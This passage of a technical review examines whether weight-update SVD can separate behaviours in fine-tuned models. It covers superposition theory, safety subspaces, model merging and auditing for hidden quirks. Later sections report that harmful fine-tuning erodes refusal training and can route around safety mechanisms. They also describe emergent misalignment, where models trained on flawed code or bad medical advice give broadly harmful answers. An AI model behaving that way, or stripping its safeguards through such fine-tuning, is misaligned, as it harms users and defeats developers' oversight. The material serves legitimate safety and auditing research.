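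x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column wᵢ of W is the network's direction for feature i, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Without the ReLU, the reconstruction error behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Storing a feature shrinks the first sum, but any overlap with other features adds interference, which is the second sum. In a linear network, the interference from surplus features always outweighs the gain. The network therefore keeps the most important features at right angles and drops the rest.

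The ReLU changes this balance. Suppose only feature i is present and the network reads out feature j. If their directions point partly away from each other, the readout is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, which is correct. Interference then does harm only when several features are present at once, which is uncommon if features are rare. With five features and two dimensions, the networks stored only the two most important features when all features were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

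Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Later theorists have mostly worked out how much a network can store in superposition and what the drawbacks are. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) surveys this work and defines superposition as feature directions overlapping while some decoder can still read each feature back accurately.

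How well stored features can be recovered depends heavily on the decoder. For example, two features can share one dimension if the hidden value is h = f₁ − f₂. Reading f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h) fails only when both are present, so the error vanishes as the features become rarer. The best linear readout, however, misses half of each feature's variance no matter how rare the features are. A linear analysis can therefore miss items that the network separates.

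Shi and colleagues also give the least possible overlap. For N unit vectors in d dimensions, the squared cosines over all ordered pairs add up to at least N(N − d)/d. This total can be spread over many pairs, so with 10,240 vectors in 5,120 dimensions, the typical cosine can be as small as 0.01.

Computing with features requires a larger network than storing the same number of them. A layer can represent a number of sparse features that grows exponentially with its width d. But Adler and Shavit proved in 2024 that if a network of fixed depth and precision must be able to carry out any task in a certain family of logic tasks, its number of weights limits it to outputting on the order of d²/log d features.

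### Weight matrices as memories

A weight matrix can itself hold items in superposition. Suppose an update stores N associations, each of which reads along qᵢ and writes along pᵢ, with all directions of length one:

ΔW = a₁p₁q₁ᵀ + a₂p₂q₂ᵀ + … + a_N p_N q_Nᵀ

Kohonen proposed this kind of memory in 1972. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, showed that gradient descent produces it when one trains a single matrix between fixed input and output vectors. To call up item i, one feeds in qᵢ and measures the output along pᵢ:

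pᵢᵀ·ΔW·qᵢ = aᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ aⱼ(pᵢ·pⱼ)(qⱼ·qᵢ)

The first term is the item's own strength. The sum is the interference from the other items, also called cross-talk. Each term in the sum contains a product of two cosines, and so does the cosine between two whole updates.

Random directions in d dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√d. The product of two such cosines is about 1/d, and N products with random signs add up to about √N/d. A 5,120 by 5,120 matrix has just 5,120 singular components, but if it stores 100,000 equally strong items, the interference is only about 6% of an item's own strength.

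Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved how many items a d × d matrix can store when their directions are random. They counted N items as stored if each input gives its own output a higher score than any of the N − 1 others. For large d, a matrix that does this exists if d² is greater than 2N ln N, but not if d² is smaller. For d = 5,120, the formula gives about 950,000 items, or 186 per singular component. A plain sum of equally strong outer products stores fewer items, about 260,000.

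A matrix of reduced rank can still store far more items than it has components. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, studied matrices restricted to a fixed fraction of full rank. By their formula, a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix with only 1,280 components can store at least 610,000 items, or nearly 480 per component. LoRA usually uses far lower ranks than this theory covers, but the result is a reason not to assume that an update with few components stores only a few items.

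Giorlandino and colleagues also predicted the distribution of singular values at the capacity limit from the rank fraction alone, and simulations matched the prediction. The singular values of such a matrix would look the same whichever random items it stored.

### The counting argument

An m by n matrix has at most min(m, n) singular components. If it stores more items than that, they cannot all have components of their own. Even when there are enough components, the SVD mixes items that are not orthogonal, as it did with the two behaviours 60° apart.

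The smallest example has three equally strong items in a plane, 120° apart, each writing along the direction it reads:

```
[1  0]     [ 0.25   -0.433]     [0.25   0.433]     [1.5  0  ]
[0  0]  +  [-0.433   0.75 ]  +  [0.433  0.75 ]  =  [0    1.5]
```

The sum has two singular components of equal strength, so any two perpendicular directions are a valid choice for them. If a program returns the two coordinate axes, deleting the first component removes all of item 1's response to its own input and a quarter of each other item's response to its own input. Deleting the second leaves item 1's response intact but removes three quarters of each other item's response.

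The network can still use the three items separately. Item 1's input produces an output of 1.5 along its own output direction and −0.75 along each of the other two. If the next layer reads these three directions through ReLUs, it receives only item 1. This fails when all three inputs arrive together at equal strength, because they cancel to zero.

The matrix doesn't even determine how many items it stores. Five items of strength 0.6 arranged in a pentagon add up to the same matrix, and so do two perpendicular items of strength 1.5.

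If the three items have strengths of 3, 2 and 1 instead, the components are unique, with singular values of 3.87 and 2.13. The top component lies 15° from the strongest item, and the other lies 15° from the weakest item and 45° from the middle one. An auditor who took the components in order of strength would find an approximation of the strongest item, then one of the weakest, and miss the middle one.

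### When there is plenty of room

Fine-tuning may use much less than a matrix's full capacity. If it adds only two or three behaviours to a matrix with thousands of dimensions, they don't have to share directions. In 5,120 dimensions, the width of Qwen2.5-32B's residual stream, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.014. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which generates artificial features to test methods for finding them, includes a step that pushes random directions further apart, but notes that they are already nearly orthogonal at large widths.

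An overlap this small hardly changes the SVD, so for practical purposes each behaviour has its own component. If flattery has strength 2, refusal has strength 1, and the cosine is 0.014 both between their inputs and between their outputs, the top component lies 0.8° from flattery and the other lies 1.6° from refusal.

The same objection applies to a theorem meant to show the limits of SVD. *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that superposition in activations carries over to weight updates. It proves that if two directions of length one overlap by γ, and an orthogonal projection changes each by at most ε, the remaining overlap is at least γ − 2ε − ε². The strength of this guarantee depends on how much directions in real updates overlap. With γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, at least 0.29 remains, so truncation cannot separate the two without damaging at least one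 of them. With γ = 0.014, however, a change of 0.7% is enough to lower the bound to zero.

Lack of room therefore cannot by itself explain mixing in a small fine-tune. Near-equal strengths are one of several possible additional factors. If flattery's strength is 1.02 instead of 2, the same cosines of 0.014 turn the top component 27° away from flattery's direction. Muon could make near-equal strengths more common.

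A behaviour may also consist of many features. On average, a random direction in 5,120 dimensions has 0.2% of its squared length in the space that ten others span, but 20% in the space that 1,000 others span. With 1,000 items of similar strength, each singular component would therefore blend many of them, even though any two items are almost orthogonal. There is some evidence for such numbers. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on refusals in Gemma 2 2B, in which Prakash and colleagues had to switch off 2,538 features, and backup features became active when others were suppressed. If each behaviour's features formed a compact group, though, a set of components might still separate the behaviours even if single components could not.

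Finally, learned directions are not random. An update acts on the activations that the pretrained model produces, so it inherits any overlaps that pretraining left between them. In Elhage and colleagues' networks, the overlaps depended on which features occurred together. When the researchers trained a network to store two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, and the features in each set always occurred together, the directions within each set were nearly orthogonal and the overlap was between the sets. Features that never occurred together often pointed in opposite directions, so they shared a dimension.

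Elhage and colleagues suggested that methods such as principal component analysis might be justified on a narrow slice of the data, where the active features are nearly orthogonal. That would support some uses of SVD, but separating behaviours is harder. Flattery and refusal usually occur in response to different prompts, and features that are rarely active together would be the most likely to share directions.

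Correlated features can also merge. When there was too little room for two features that always appeared together, the networks stored their sum as a single direction and dropped their difference. No decomposition of the weights could separate the two features, because the networks no longer distinguished them.

### Sparse dictionaries

If items outnumber dimensions, a decomposition has to allow more pieces than the SVD does. An overcomplete dictionary is a list of more directions than there are dimensions. A sparse dictionary describes each data point using only a few entries, and the entries need not be orthogonal. Researchers often learn such dictionaries from a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network with a wide hidden layer in which few units are active at a time.

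Some methods apply the idea to weights. *CoSpaDi* (2025), a method for compressing language models, treats the columns of a weight matrix as the data points. It builds each column from a few directions selected for that column from a longer list, whereas truncated SVD uses the same few directions for every column. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits a matrix into rank-one pieces, which may outnumber its rows and columns. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares a later method of this kind to an SVD with more pieces than the matrix's rank, where each piece groups parts of the matrix that have similar effects on the rest of the network.

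These methods can find oblique directions only if they have information that the matrix lacks. In the triangle example, the matrix doesn't show whether there are two, three or five items, but recorded activations can. If usually only one item is active at a time, the activations lie along three rays, which a dictionary can pick out. If all three are usually active together, the activations fill the plane and no longer form distinct rays.

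So the features must be sparse, and there must be enough data to see each one alone or in varied combinations. Each must also be a single direction, which rules out features such as the days of the week. According to Shi and colleagues, one analysis found that the best solutions of sparse autoencoders match the true features only under strict sparsity conditions. Accurate reconstruction does not prove a match either. In another study, autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

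An auditor with nothing but ΔW is poorly placed to meet these conditions. The columns of ΔW could serve as data points, as in CoSpaDi, but column k equals

a₁q₁ₖp₁ + a₂q₂ₖp₂ + … + a_N q_Nₖ p_N

where qᵢₖ is the k-th coordinate of qᵢ. This is a sparse combination only if few items read coordinate k. Since the main stream of activations has no preferred axes, most items will read most coordinates a little. Methods that judge pieces by their effects avoid this problem by running the model on text, but ordinary text may never activate a behaviour with a rare trigger.

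Zhang and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to whole weight updates to merge models trained for different tasks. The merged model averaged 31.56 across mathematics, programming and instruction following, compared with 30.80 when principal component analysis replaced the autoencoder and 31.01 when a random projection did. On programming, the autoencoder beat principal component analysis by 0.61 points, or one problem out of 164, and the random projection beat both. The autoencoder may have helped a little, but such small differences are weak evidence that it found the true directions.

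### Groups that share a subspace

Ivanov and colleagues offer a more hopeful view of what an orthogonal decomposition can recover. Their example has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along an axis perpendicular to it. If W has the five directions as its columns, then

WWᵀ = 1.5 × (projection onto the plane) + 2 × (projection onto the axis)

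An update of this form has singular values of 2, 1.5 and 1.5. The top component represents the coin game and responds to heads and tails with opposite signs. The other two span the plane of the hand game in an arbitrary orientation. The SVD separates the two games but not the five features.

They prove that this happens whenever the features use the available dimensions fully. Each feature has a share of a dimension,

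Dᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

which is 1 for a feature orthogonal to all others, 2/3 for each corner of the triangle and 1/2 for heads or tails. These shares can never add up to more than the rank of W. If they reach it, every feature lies entirely within one eigenspace of WWᵀ, meaning a set of directions that WWᵀ stretches by the same factor. Features in different eigenspaces are orthogonal and do not interfere. Within each eigenspace, the features are spread so evenly that no direction is stronger than any other, so the SVD cannot tell them apart. It also can't separate two unrelated groups that happen to have the same factor.

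An auditor would therefore look for one behaviour in a block of components with equal singular values, rather than in a single component. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features each, and in nearly all of them the shares added up to almost the full number of dimensions. The match was poorest where features were rarest, and a few features there were spread over several eigenspaces.

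A small fine-tune may not meet the condition. Two equally strong items 60° apart have shares of 0.8 each, which add up to 1.6 instead of 2, so the theorem does not apply to them. Real updates also read and write along different directions, so unless the outputs are orthogonal, ΔWᵀΔW reflects their arrangement as well as that of the inputs. Ivanov and colleagues confirmed only in toy models that features use the available dimensions fully, and nobody had yet directly measured whether features in real networks each lie in a single eigenspace.

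## Overlap between updates that teach different things

Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are almost at right angles, but the directions in a weight update depend on the training data and the pretrained model, so only experiments can show how much they overlap. Some researchers fine-tune the same model for different tasks, such as solving mathematics problems and answering dangerous requests, and compare the updates. Others add updates from separate training runs and measure how much the tasks interfere with each other.

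### Useful and harmful training

Several defences against harmful fine-tuning assume that safety has its own directions in the weights. Alignment training updates a base model's weights so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. If the strongest directions of that update encode safety, a developer could protect the model by filtering later updates along those directions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, using Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

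They fully fine-tuned the aligned models on three kinds of data. The useful data were 20,000 mathematics word problems, the harmful data were 4,000 examples of unsafe answers, and the mixed data were 80% mathematics and 20% harmful. For each weight matrix, they took the k strongest left singular vectors of the alignment update as the columns of a matrix Uₖ. These split the new update ΔW into two parts:

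ΔW = UₖUₖᵀ·ΔW + (I − UₖUₖᵀ)·ΔW

The first part writes only along the k chosen output directions, and the second writes only at right angles to them. Ponkshe and colleagues added one part at a time to the aligned model. They measured usefulness by accuracy on GSM8K, and harmfulness by having GPT-4o-mini grade the model's answers to dangerous requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5. As controls, they used k singular vectors drawn at random from the same alignment update, or the top k singular vectors of a random matrix.

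The alignment directions held the same share of the new update as random directions did, whether the update was useful or harmful, and the share grew in proportion to k. However, the alignment directions differed from random directions in their effect. The table compares the top quarter of the alignment update's directions with a random quarter, using mathematics scores for the useful update and harmfulness scores for the harmful one.

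| Model | Mathematics, aligned → fine-tuned | Top quarter only | Random quarter only | Harmfulness, aligned → fine-tuned | Top quarter only | Random quarter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% → 36% | 21% | 16% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% → 61% | 53% | 50% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61% → 72% | 64% | 63% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% → 81% | 74% | 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 |
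| Llama 2 7B | 20% → 30% | 24% | 23% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions strengthen both useful and harmful learning, and so reflect where the model is sensitive to change rather than safety. The top directions clearly make harmful training more effective, but in the larger models it is uncertain whether they do the same for useful training. Averaged over the five models, the top quarter of directions produced 37% of the full rise in harmfulness, compared with 17% for a random quarter. For mathematics the figures were 29% and 19%, but in the three largest models the scores for the top and random quarters differ by a single point, which is within chance for a test of about 1,300 questions.

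General damage to the model does not explain the results. In the two Qwen models that Ponkshe and colleagues checked, general knowledge scores stayed within about a point across all projections, and the models refused only 3–6% of harmless prompts. Restricting the projection to single layers did not separate safety from learning. The pattern recurred when they replaced the alignment update with one from training a base model only on safe answers, and when they used DPO for the safety training.

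These projections filter only the output directions of an update. Useful and harmful updates could still respond to different inputs, so a model could keep the two behaviours separate when it runs. The singular components would mix them anyway, because the SVD requires both its input directions and its output directions to be orthogonal.

Training on the mixed data comes closest to an auditor's problem, because a single update then holds both the mathematics and the harmful behaviour. In Qwen2.5 3B, this training raised mathematics accuracy from 61% to 73% and harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99. Ponkshe and colleagues report that removing the top alignment directions lowered both scores. It lowered mathematics accuracy more than removing random directions did, and reduced harmfulness by about as much. However, their tables for this experiment are labelled as the opposite projection, which keeps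 the selected directions, and the scores do rise as more directions are selected. If that label is correct, keeping the top three quarters of the directions preserved 58% of the gain in mathematics and 56% of the rise in harmfulness.

### Measuring the overlap

A failed filter leaves open whether safety has directions of its own somewhere else. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the updates with one another. For each update, they took the fewest left singular vectors that cover a chosen share of its squared size. If the k₁ vectors from one update are the columns of Q₁ and the k₂ vectors from another are the columns of Q₂, then

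overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The numerator sums the squared cosines between each direction in one update and each direction in the other. The overlap is 0 if the two sets are orthogonal and 1 if the smaller set lies within the space spanned by the larger. Two random sets of k₁ and k₂ directions in d dimensions have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d. With 400 and 1,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.24, so only an overlap above that would suggest shared structure.

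If safety had its own subspace, the alignment update and the harmful update should overlap more than other pairs, since one teaches refusal and the other undoes it. The measure squares the cosines, so opposite signs do not affect it. All pairs overlapped more than expected by chance, but the alignment and harmful updates were not the pair that overlapped most in any layer of any model. The useful and harmful updates tended to overlap most. In the models trained only on safe answers, the useful update and the safety update overlapped most.

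Part of this could come from how the updates were produced. The useful and harmful updates started from the same aligned model and used the same optimiser and learning rate, whereas the alignment update came from a company's much longer training. These differences cannot explain the results for the models trained only on safe answers, where the useful and harmful updates again shared a starting point but were not the closest pair.

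A more serious limitation is that the measure averages over many directions. If refusal depended on a single direction that both updates used fully, and the smaller subspace had 400 directions, that direction would add only 1/400, or 0.0025, to the overlap. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large subspace shared by safety-related updates, but it could easily miss a small one. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a single direction in a model's activations can control refusal, but argue that this does not make it part of a stable subspace specific to safety. Their wording is sometimes stronger, as when they conclude that safety "is not linearly separable" in language models.

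They also looked for separation in the activations by comparing directions across several datasets, using 5,000 prompts from each. The directions from two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with those from mathematics problems. But harmful prompts vary widely in topic and form, so this too is weak evidence against the idea that they all share a few directions.

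### Ranks that matter mainly for safety

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) had already found such a small set in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. They estimated that about 2.5% of the ranks in the weight matrices are critical for refusing dangerous requests but contribute little to general usefulness, measured as average accuracy on six standard tests. In a matrix of rank 4,096, that is about 100 ranks.

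Wei and colleagues and Ponkshe and colleagues reached apparently conflicting results because they asked different questions. Wei and colleagues used labelled examples of refusal and ordinary helpfulness to define which ranks count as safety-critical. Such examples make it possible to measure any part of one behaviour that the other lacks, even when the two share most of their directions. Ponkshe and colleagues chose the strongest directions in an update without using such examples, and the safety-specific part need not be the strongest. The 2.5% is therefore evidence that some separation exists, but not that it can be found without labelled examples.

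The matrices also differ, because Wei and colleagues analysed the chat model's full weights, which include everything from pretraining. Their ranks depend on how the model responds to particular text, and need not resemble any singular component of the alignment update. The two groups also defined usefulness differently. Wei and colleagues checked whether the model kept abilities it already had, while Ponkshe and colleagues checked how well it learned a new one. A direction could matter little for answering general knowledge questions and still be important for learning mathematics.

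Wei and colleagues also found that freezing the safety-critical weights did not stop further fine-tuning from eroding safety, except when the changes were small. They suggest that harmful fine-tuning can create new pathways around the old safety mechanism. If it does, the harmful update need not overlap much with the alignment update, even in a model where safety depends on a small, well-defined set of ranks. The low overlap that Ponkshe and colleagues measured would then reflect how training undoes safety rather than how the model stores it.

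### Adding updates from separate training runs

Model merging offers cleaner evidence, because each update comes from a known task. The simplest method, task arithmetic, multiplies the updates of several fine-tuned models by a common factor and adds them to the base weights. If the updates used separate directions, the merged model should retain most of the fine-tuned models' performance on each task.

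In *Task Singular Vectors*, Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025) merged versions of the image model CLIP, each fine-tuned to classify one kind of image, such as handwritten digits, cars or satellite photographs. On eight tasks, the separate fine-tuned models of the smallest size averaged 92.8% accuracy, compared with 48.3% for the base model. Combining them by task arithmetic, which adds their updates to the base model, gave a single model with 70.8% accuracy and so lost about half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

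The matrices had enough directions for each task to use its own. Gargiulo and colleagues found that keeping just 3% of each update's singular components lowered mean accuracy over 20 tasks by only 1.5%. (The thesis *Model Merging* attributes this concentration to the low rank of the gradients that make up an update.) In a matrix with 768 singular components, 3% is about 23, so 20 tasks could each have used separate directions and taken up only 460. But the tasks were trained in independent runs, and nothing in training kept their updates from using the same directions. When a model learns several behaviours in the same run, any interference between them raises the error, and gradient descent can reduce that interference. Results from merging therefore probably overstate how much behaviours interfere when a model learns them together.

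To measure the overlap, Gargiulo and colleagues place the left singular vectors of all the updates side by side in a matrix U, the right singular vectors in V, and the singular values on the diagonal of Σ. Their interference score is

‖(UᵀU − I)·Σ·(VᵀV − I)‖₁

where the bars stand for adding up the absolute values of the entries. UᵀU contains the cosines between all pairs of output directions, and subtracting the identity matrix I removes each direction's cosine with itself. VᵀV does the same for input directions. For flattery with strength 2 and refusal with strength 1, with both their inputs and their outputs 60° apart, the calculation is

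```
[0    0.5]   [2  0]   [0    0.5]     [0.25  0  ]
[0.5  0  ] · [0  1] · [0.5  0  ]  =  [0     0.5]
```

and the score is 0.75. At 80° it would be 0.09. Like the cosine between whole updates, it is zero even if only the inputs or only the outputs are at right angles. A low score therefore means that two updates can be added without disturbing each other much, not that the SVD of their sum would recover them.

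The merging method reduces the score by forcing the singular vectors to be orthogonal. For T tasks, it keeps the strongest 1/T of each update's components and then replaces the vectors in U with the closest set of orthogonal ones. If the SVD of U is PDQᵀ, this set is PQᵀ. The method does the same for V and rebuilds the merged update with the original singular values.

In the 60° example, this step turns flattery's direction from 0° to −15° and refusal's from 60° to 75°, which puts them at right angles. Flattery's response to its own input is then 1.93 and refusal's is 1.07, close to their strengths of 2 and 1 before merging. Simple addition gives 2.25 and 1.5. Each behaviour also gets its own singular component, in the sense that truncating the new matrix to rank one would leave 13% of refusal's response, compared with 79% after simple addition. The method requires knowing which vectors came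 from which task, and an auditor who has only the summed ΔW lacks that information.

The table shows average accuracy for the smallest CLIP model.

| Model | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.3% | 57.2% | 56.1% |
| Task arithmetic | 70.8% | 65.3% | 60.5% |
| Merging with orthogonal task singular vectors | 85.9% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Separate fine-tuned models | 92.8% | 90.9% | 91.4% |

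For the largest CLIP model, the merged version came within three points of the separate ones on eight tasks, at 93.0% against 95.8%.

Gargiulo and colleagues also tested truncation and orthogonalising separately, scoring each merged model as a percentage of the separate models' accuracy. On eight tasks, task arithmetic reached 76.5%. Truncation alone lowered this to 75.2%, so the interference cannot have come mainly from the weak components. Orthogonalising alone raised it to 82.6%, and both steps together raised it to 92.3%. Orthogonalising works better after truncation because a 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 mutually orthogonal vectors, which is enough for 96 from each task but not for the full 768 from each.

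The improvement shows that overlap between leading components was reducing accuracy, but some of the gain may not come from separating the tasks. Orthogonalising also stops shared directions from adding up to an excessive strength, which would help even if it did not separate the tasks. Interference was highest in the early layers and much lower in the deep ones. Gargiulo and colleagues attribute this to the general visual features that early layers compute for every task. If the same holds for language models, an auditor would have a better chance of finding separate behaviours in later layers.

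Two weight updates can have a low cosine similarity overall and still share much of their top singular subspaces, where most of the harmful interference occurs. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a finding by Marczak and colleagues that the cosine similarity between whole updates correlates only weakly with the benefit of merging them.

Updates are still a better place to look for separate behaviours than the full weights. Qiu, Wu and Yao (2025) report in *Superpose Singular Features for Model Merging* that the singular vectors of fine-tuned weight matrices share more features across tasks than the updates' singular vectors do. This is expected, since every fine-tuned matrix contains the same pretrained weights.

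### When tasks point in different directions

Less overlap does not always make merging easier. Wu and Pan (2026), in *GRAM*, study merging methods that squeeze several updates into one update of rank r. If the r columns of B are the shared output directions, and θ₁ to θᵣ are the angles between the space they span and the space of one task's output directions, the part of the task's directions that the merged update cannot represent is

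sin²θ₁ + sin²θ₂ + … + sin²θᵣ

A low-rank merge keeps only the part of a task's update that lies within the shared space, so it removes an orthogonal update entirely. The task that is easiest to separate from the others is therefore also the most likely to be discarded, unless its singular values are large.

Wu and Pan give results for language models, for which there is less evidence on merging. They used rank-16 LoRA updates of Flan-T5-Base, a 2022 text model, for eight language tasks. Averaging the updates lowered the mean score from 84.6 to 78.2, but the loss varied widely between tasks. Accuracy fell from 82.7% to 59.7% on judging whether one sentence implies another, and the score fell from 87.4 to 72.0 on rating how similar two sentences are. Four of the other six tasks changed by less than two points. According to Wu and Pan, the tasks that lose the most in a global merge are those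 whose subspaces are furthest from the rest. Merging the tasks in two groups with similar subspaces helped these tasks most.

The same could happen when an auditor truncates the update of a model that has learned several behaviours. Behaviours that share output directions raise one another's singular values, while a behaviour with its own directions survives only if it is strong enough alone. A hidden quirk that has little in common with the rest of the fine-tuning might therefore have an unusually clean component and still disappear when the auditor truncates the update to rank one.

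### Strong components help and disturb the most

In the *AdaRank* experiment, the strongest components reduced the error on their own task most when added to a merged model, but they also raised the error on other tasks most. If each strong component held only one task's skill, adding it should have left the other tasks unaffected. The effect on another task depended on that task's content. Components from a model trained on handwritten digits also helped with photographed house numbers, but they harmed texture recognition.

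Size partly explains this, since a component with a larger singular value changes the model more in every respect. But size cannot explain the similar pattern in Ponkshe and colleagues' experiment, where the top and random directions held equal shares of the update. In both experiments, higher-ranked SVD components had larger effects on the model, but those effects were not limited to one behaviour.

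*AdaRank* uses the finding to merge models better. It switches each component of each task's update on or off, choosing the settings that make the merged model's predictions on unlabelled test images more confident. On eight vision tasks, the switches alone raised the accuracy of task arithmetic from 69.2% to 79.9%, and adjusting a scaling factor for each layer at the same time raised it to 87.9%. Keeping all of the strongest 16% of components gave 68.8%, while choosing among them gave 87.5%. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from leaving out strong components that caused conflict and from rescaling layers, without using the weaker components.

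One result gives more support to separation. When the researchers set the switches using the correct labels, the merged model's error fell to the level of the separate models. Selecting whole singular components, without rotating any, was therefore enough to combine eight tasks in one model. But the researchers set 294,912 switches using labels from the test data, so the selection may have fitted that data in particular. They also started from eight separate updates, each with its own SVD.

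The method helped language models much less. On seven text classification tasks with RoBERTa, a 2019 model, it raised task arithmetic's average score from 0.672 to 0.703, while the separate models reached 0.848. Either the tasks' components interfere more in language models, or the model's confidence is a less reliable guide to which components to keep.

### Weak components and unfamiliar data

An auditor who truncates an update to its top component assumes that removing the rest loses little. Gargiulo and colleagues' vision models support this, but Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) found in *Model soups need only one ingredient* that the loss depends on the task. They reproduced the result on 20 small image tasks, where a few components per matrix were enough. They then truncated CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 categories. Even when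 the components they kept held 95% of the update's squared size, accuracy fell substantially on ImageNet and on five test sets of unfamiliar images, such as sketches and objects in odd positions.

The weak components of such an update cannot be mere noise, since removing them lowered accuracy. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues propose that the strong components adapt the model to its new task, while the weak ones carry information that helps it generalise. The components would then have different roles, but only roughly, because truncation also lowered accuracy on the familiar images.

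Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues built a method on this idea that keeps both the strong and weak parts of the update but rescales them. It improved accuracy on unfamiliar images for all 70 models tested. For the worst of these, average accuracy over the five test sets rose from 36.7% to 44.2%, and ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.5% to 78.6%. This gain is weaker evidence about the weak components than the truncation result, because the method also shrinks the whole update. If the weak part holds a fifth of the squared size, the method multiplies it by at least 0.45 and the strong part by at most 0.55, which cuts the update roughly in half. That moves the model back towards its pretrained starting point, which had scored 46.2% on the unfamiliar images, so some recovery would be expected. They also found that combining their method with interpolation between the starting point and the fine-tuned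 model gave a better balance than interpolation alone.

Sun and Troitskii's edit had the opposite effect: removing weak components made their classifiers rely less on spurious cues. Both results can be right if weak components hold whatever a model learned only weakly from its training data. They may hold the shortcut when the dataset contains a misleading one, and knowledge about rare kinds of image when the dataset is broad, like ImageNet. A component's position in the ranking would then indicate how strongly the model learned something, regardless of whether it was worth learning.

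Most of this evidence on weak components comes from image classifiers. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also applied their reweighting to Qwen3-0.6B models trained on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where it raised scores by 0.7 to 1.9 points. Those gains are small and come from reweighting the weak components rather than removing them.

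## What counts as one behaviour

Every test of separation so far has used behaviours that people defined in advance. Ponkshe and colleagues, for instance, divided their training data into useful and harmful. Gradient descent does not use these definitions, and the change it makes may cover more than the behaviour the examples were meant to teach, or only part of it. An update could therefore separate cleanly into units that still mix the behaviours an auditor has in mind.

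### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an unmentioned security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, an effect called emergent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, report harmful answers roughly 20% of the time for GPT-4o and about 50% for the later GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips has a similar effect.

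Most people would say the medical dataset teaches one behaviour, giving bad medical advice. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can learn only that behaviour. In the group's early runs, a model fine-tuned on about 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not produce a model that gave bad advice only on medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when one sixth of the mixture was bad advice. When the researchers diluted the bad advice enough to prevent this, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

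They succeeded by adding a penalty:

total loss = error on the bad medical answers + β × change in predictions on other subjects

The change is the KL divergence, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. With a large β, the model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions and no misaligned answers to the general ones. So a narrow solution exists, but ordinary training doesn't produce it.

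### Why training prefers the general solution

The medical examples alone give no reason to prefer either solution, because the training loss never measures what the model does on other subjects. The researchers therefore compared the two solutions on the medical data for a rank-32 LoRA, a rank-1 LoRA and a steering vector (a fixed list of numbers added to the activations), each applied at the middle layer of a 48-layer model.

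To measure efficiency, they multiplied each solution's trained parameters by a range of factors and recorded the training loss at each resulting norm. The narrow solution usually needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's. To measure stability, they mixed random noise into the parameters:

x′ = √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y

Here x is the trained solution, y is noise at right angles to it, and ε sets the amount of noise. The narrow solution's loss rose more at every noise level.

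Both quantities affect which solution gradient descent finds. Because fine-tuning starts from an update of zero and moves in small steps, it is likely to reach a low-loss solution with a small norm early. Training on small batches also constantly disturbs the weights, so it stays more easily at a solution that tolerates disturbance.

When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the model reverted to the general solution. The penalty may have raised the narrow solution's loss by restricting what the model could do on medical questions, but if that were the whole explanation, the model might have improved while staying narrow once the penalty was gone. The reversion is the most direct evidence of what gradient descent does, because it was observed during training rather than inferred from norms and noise.

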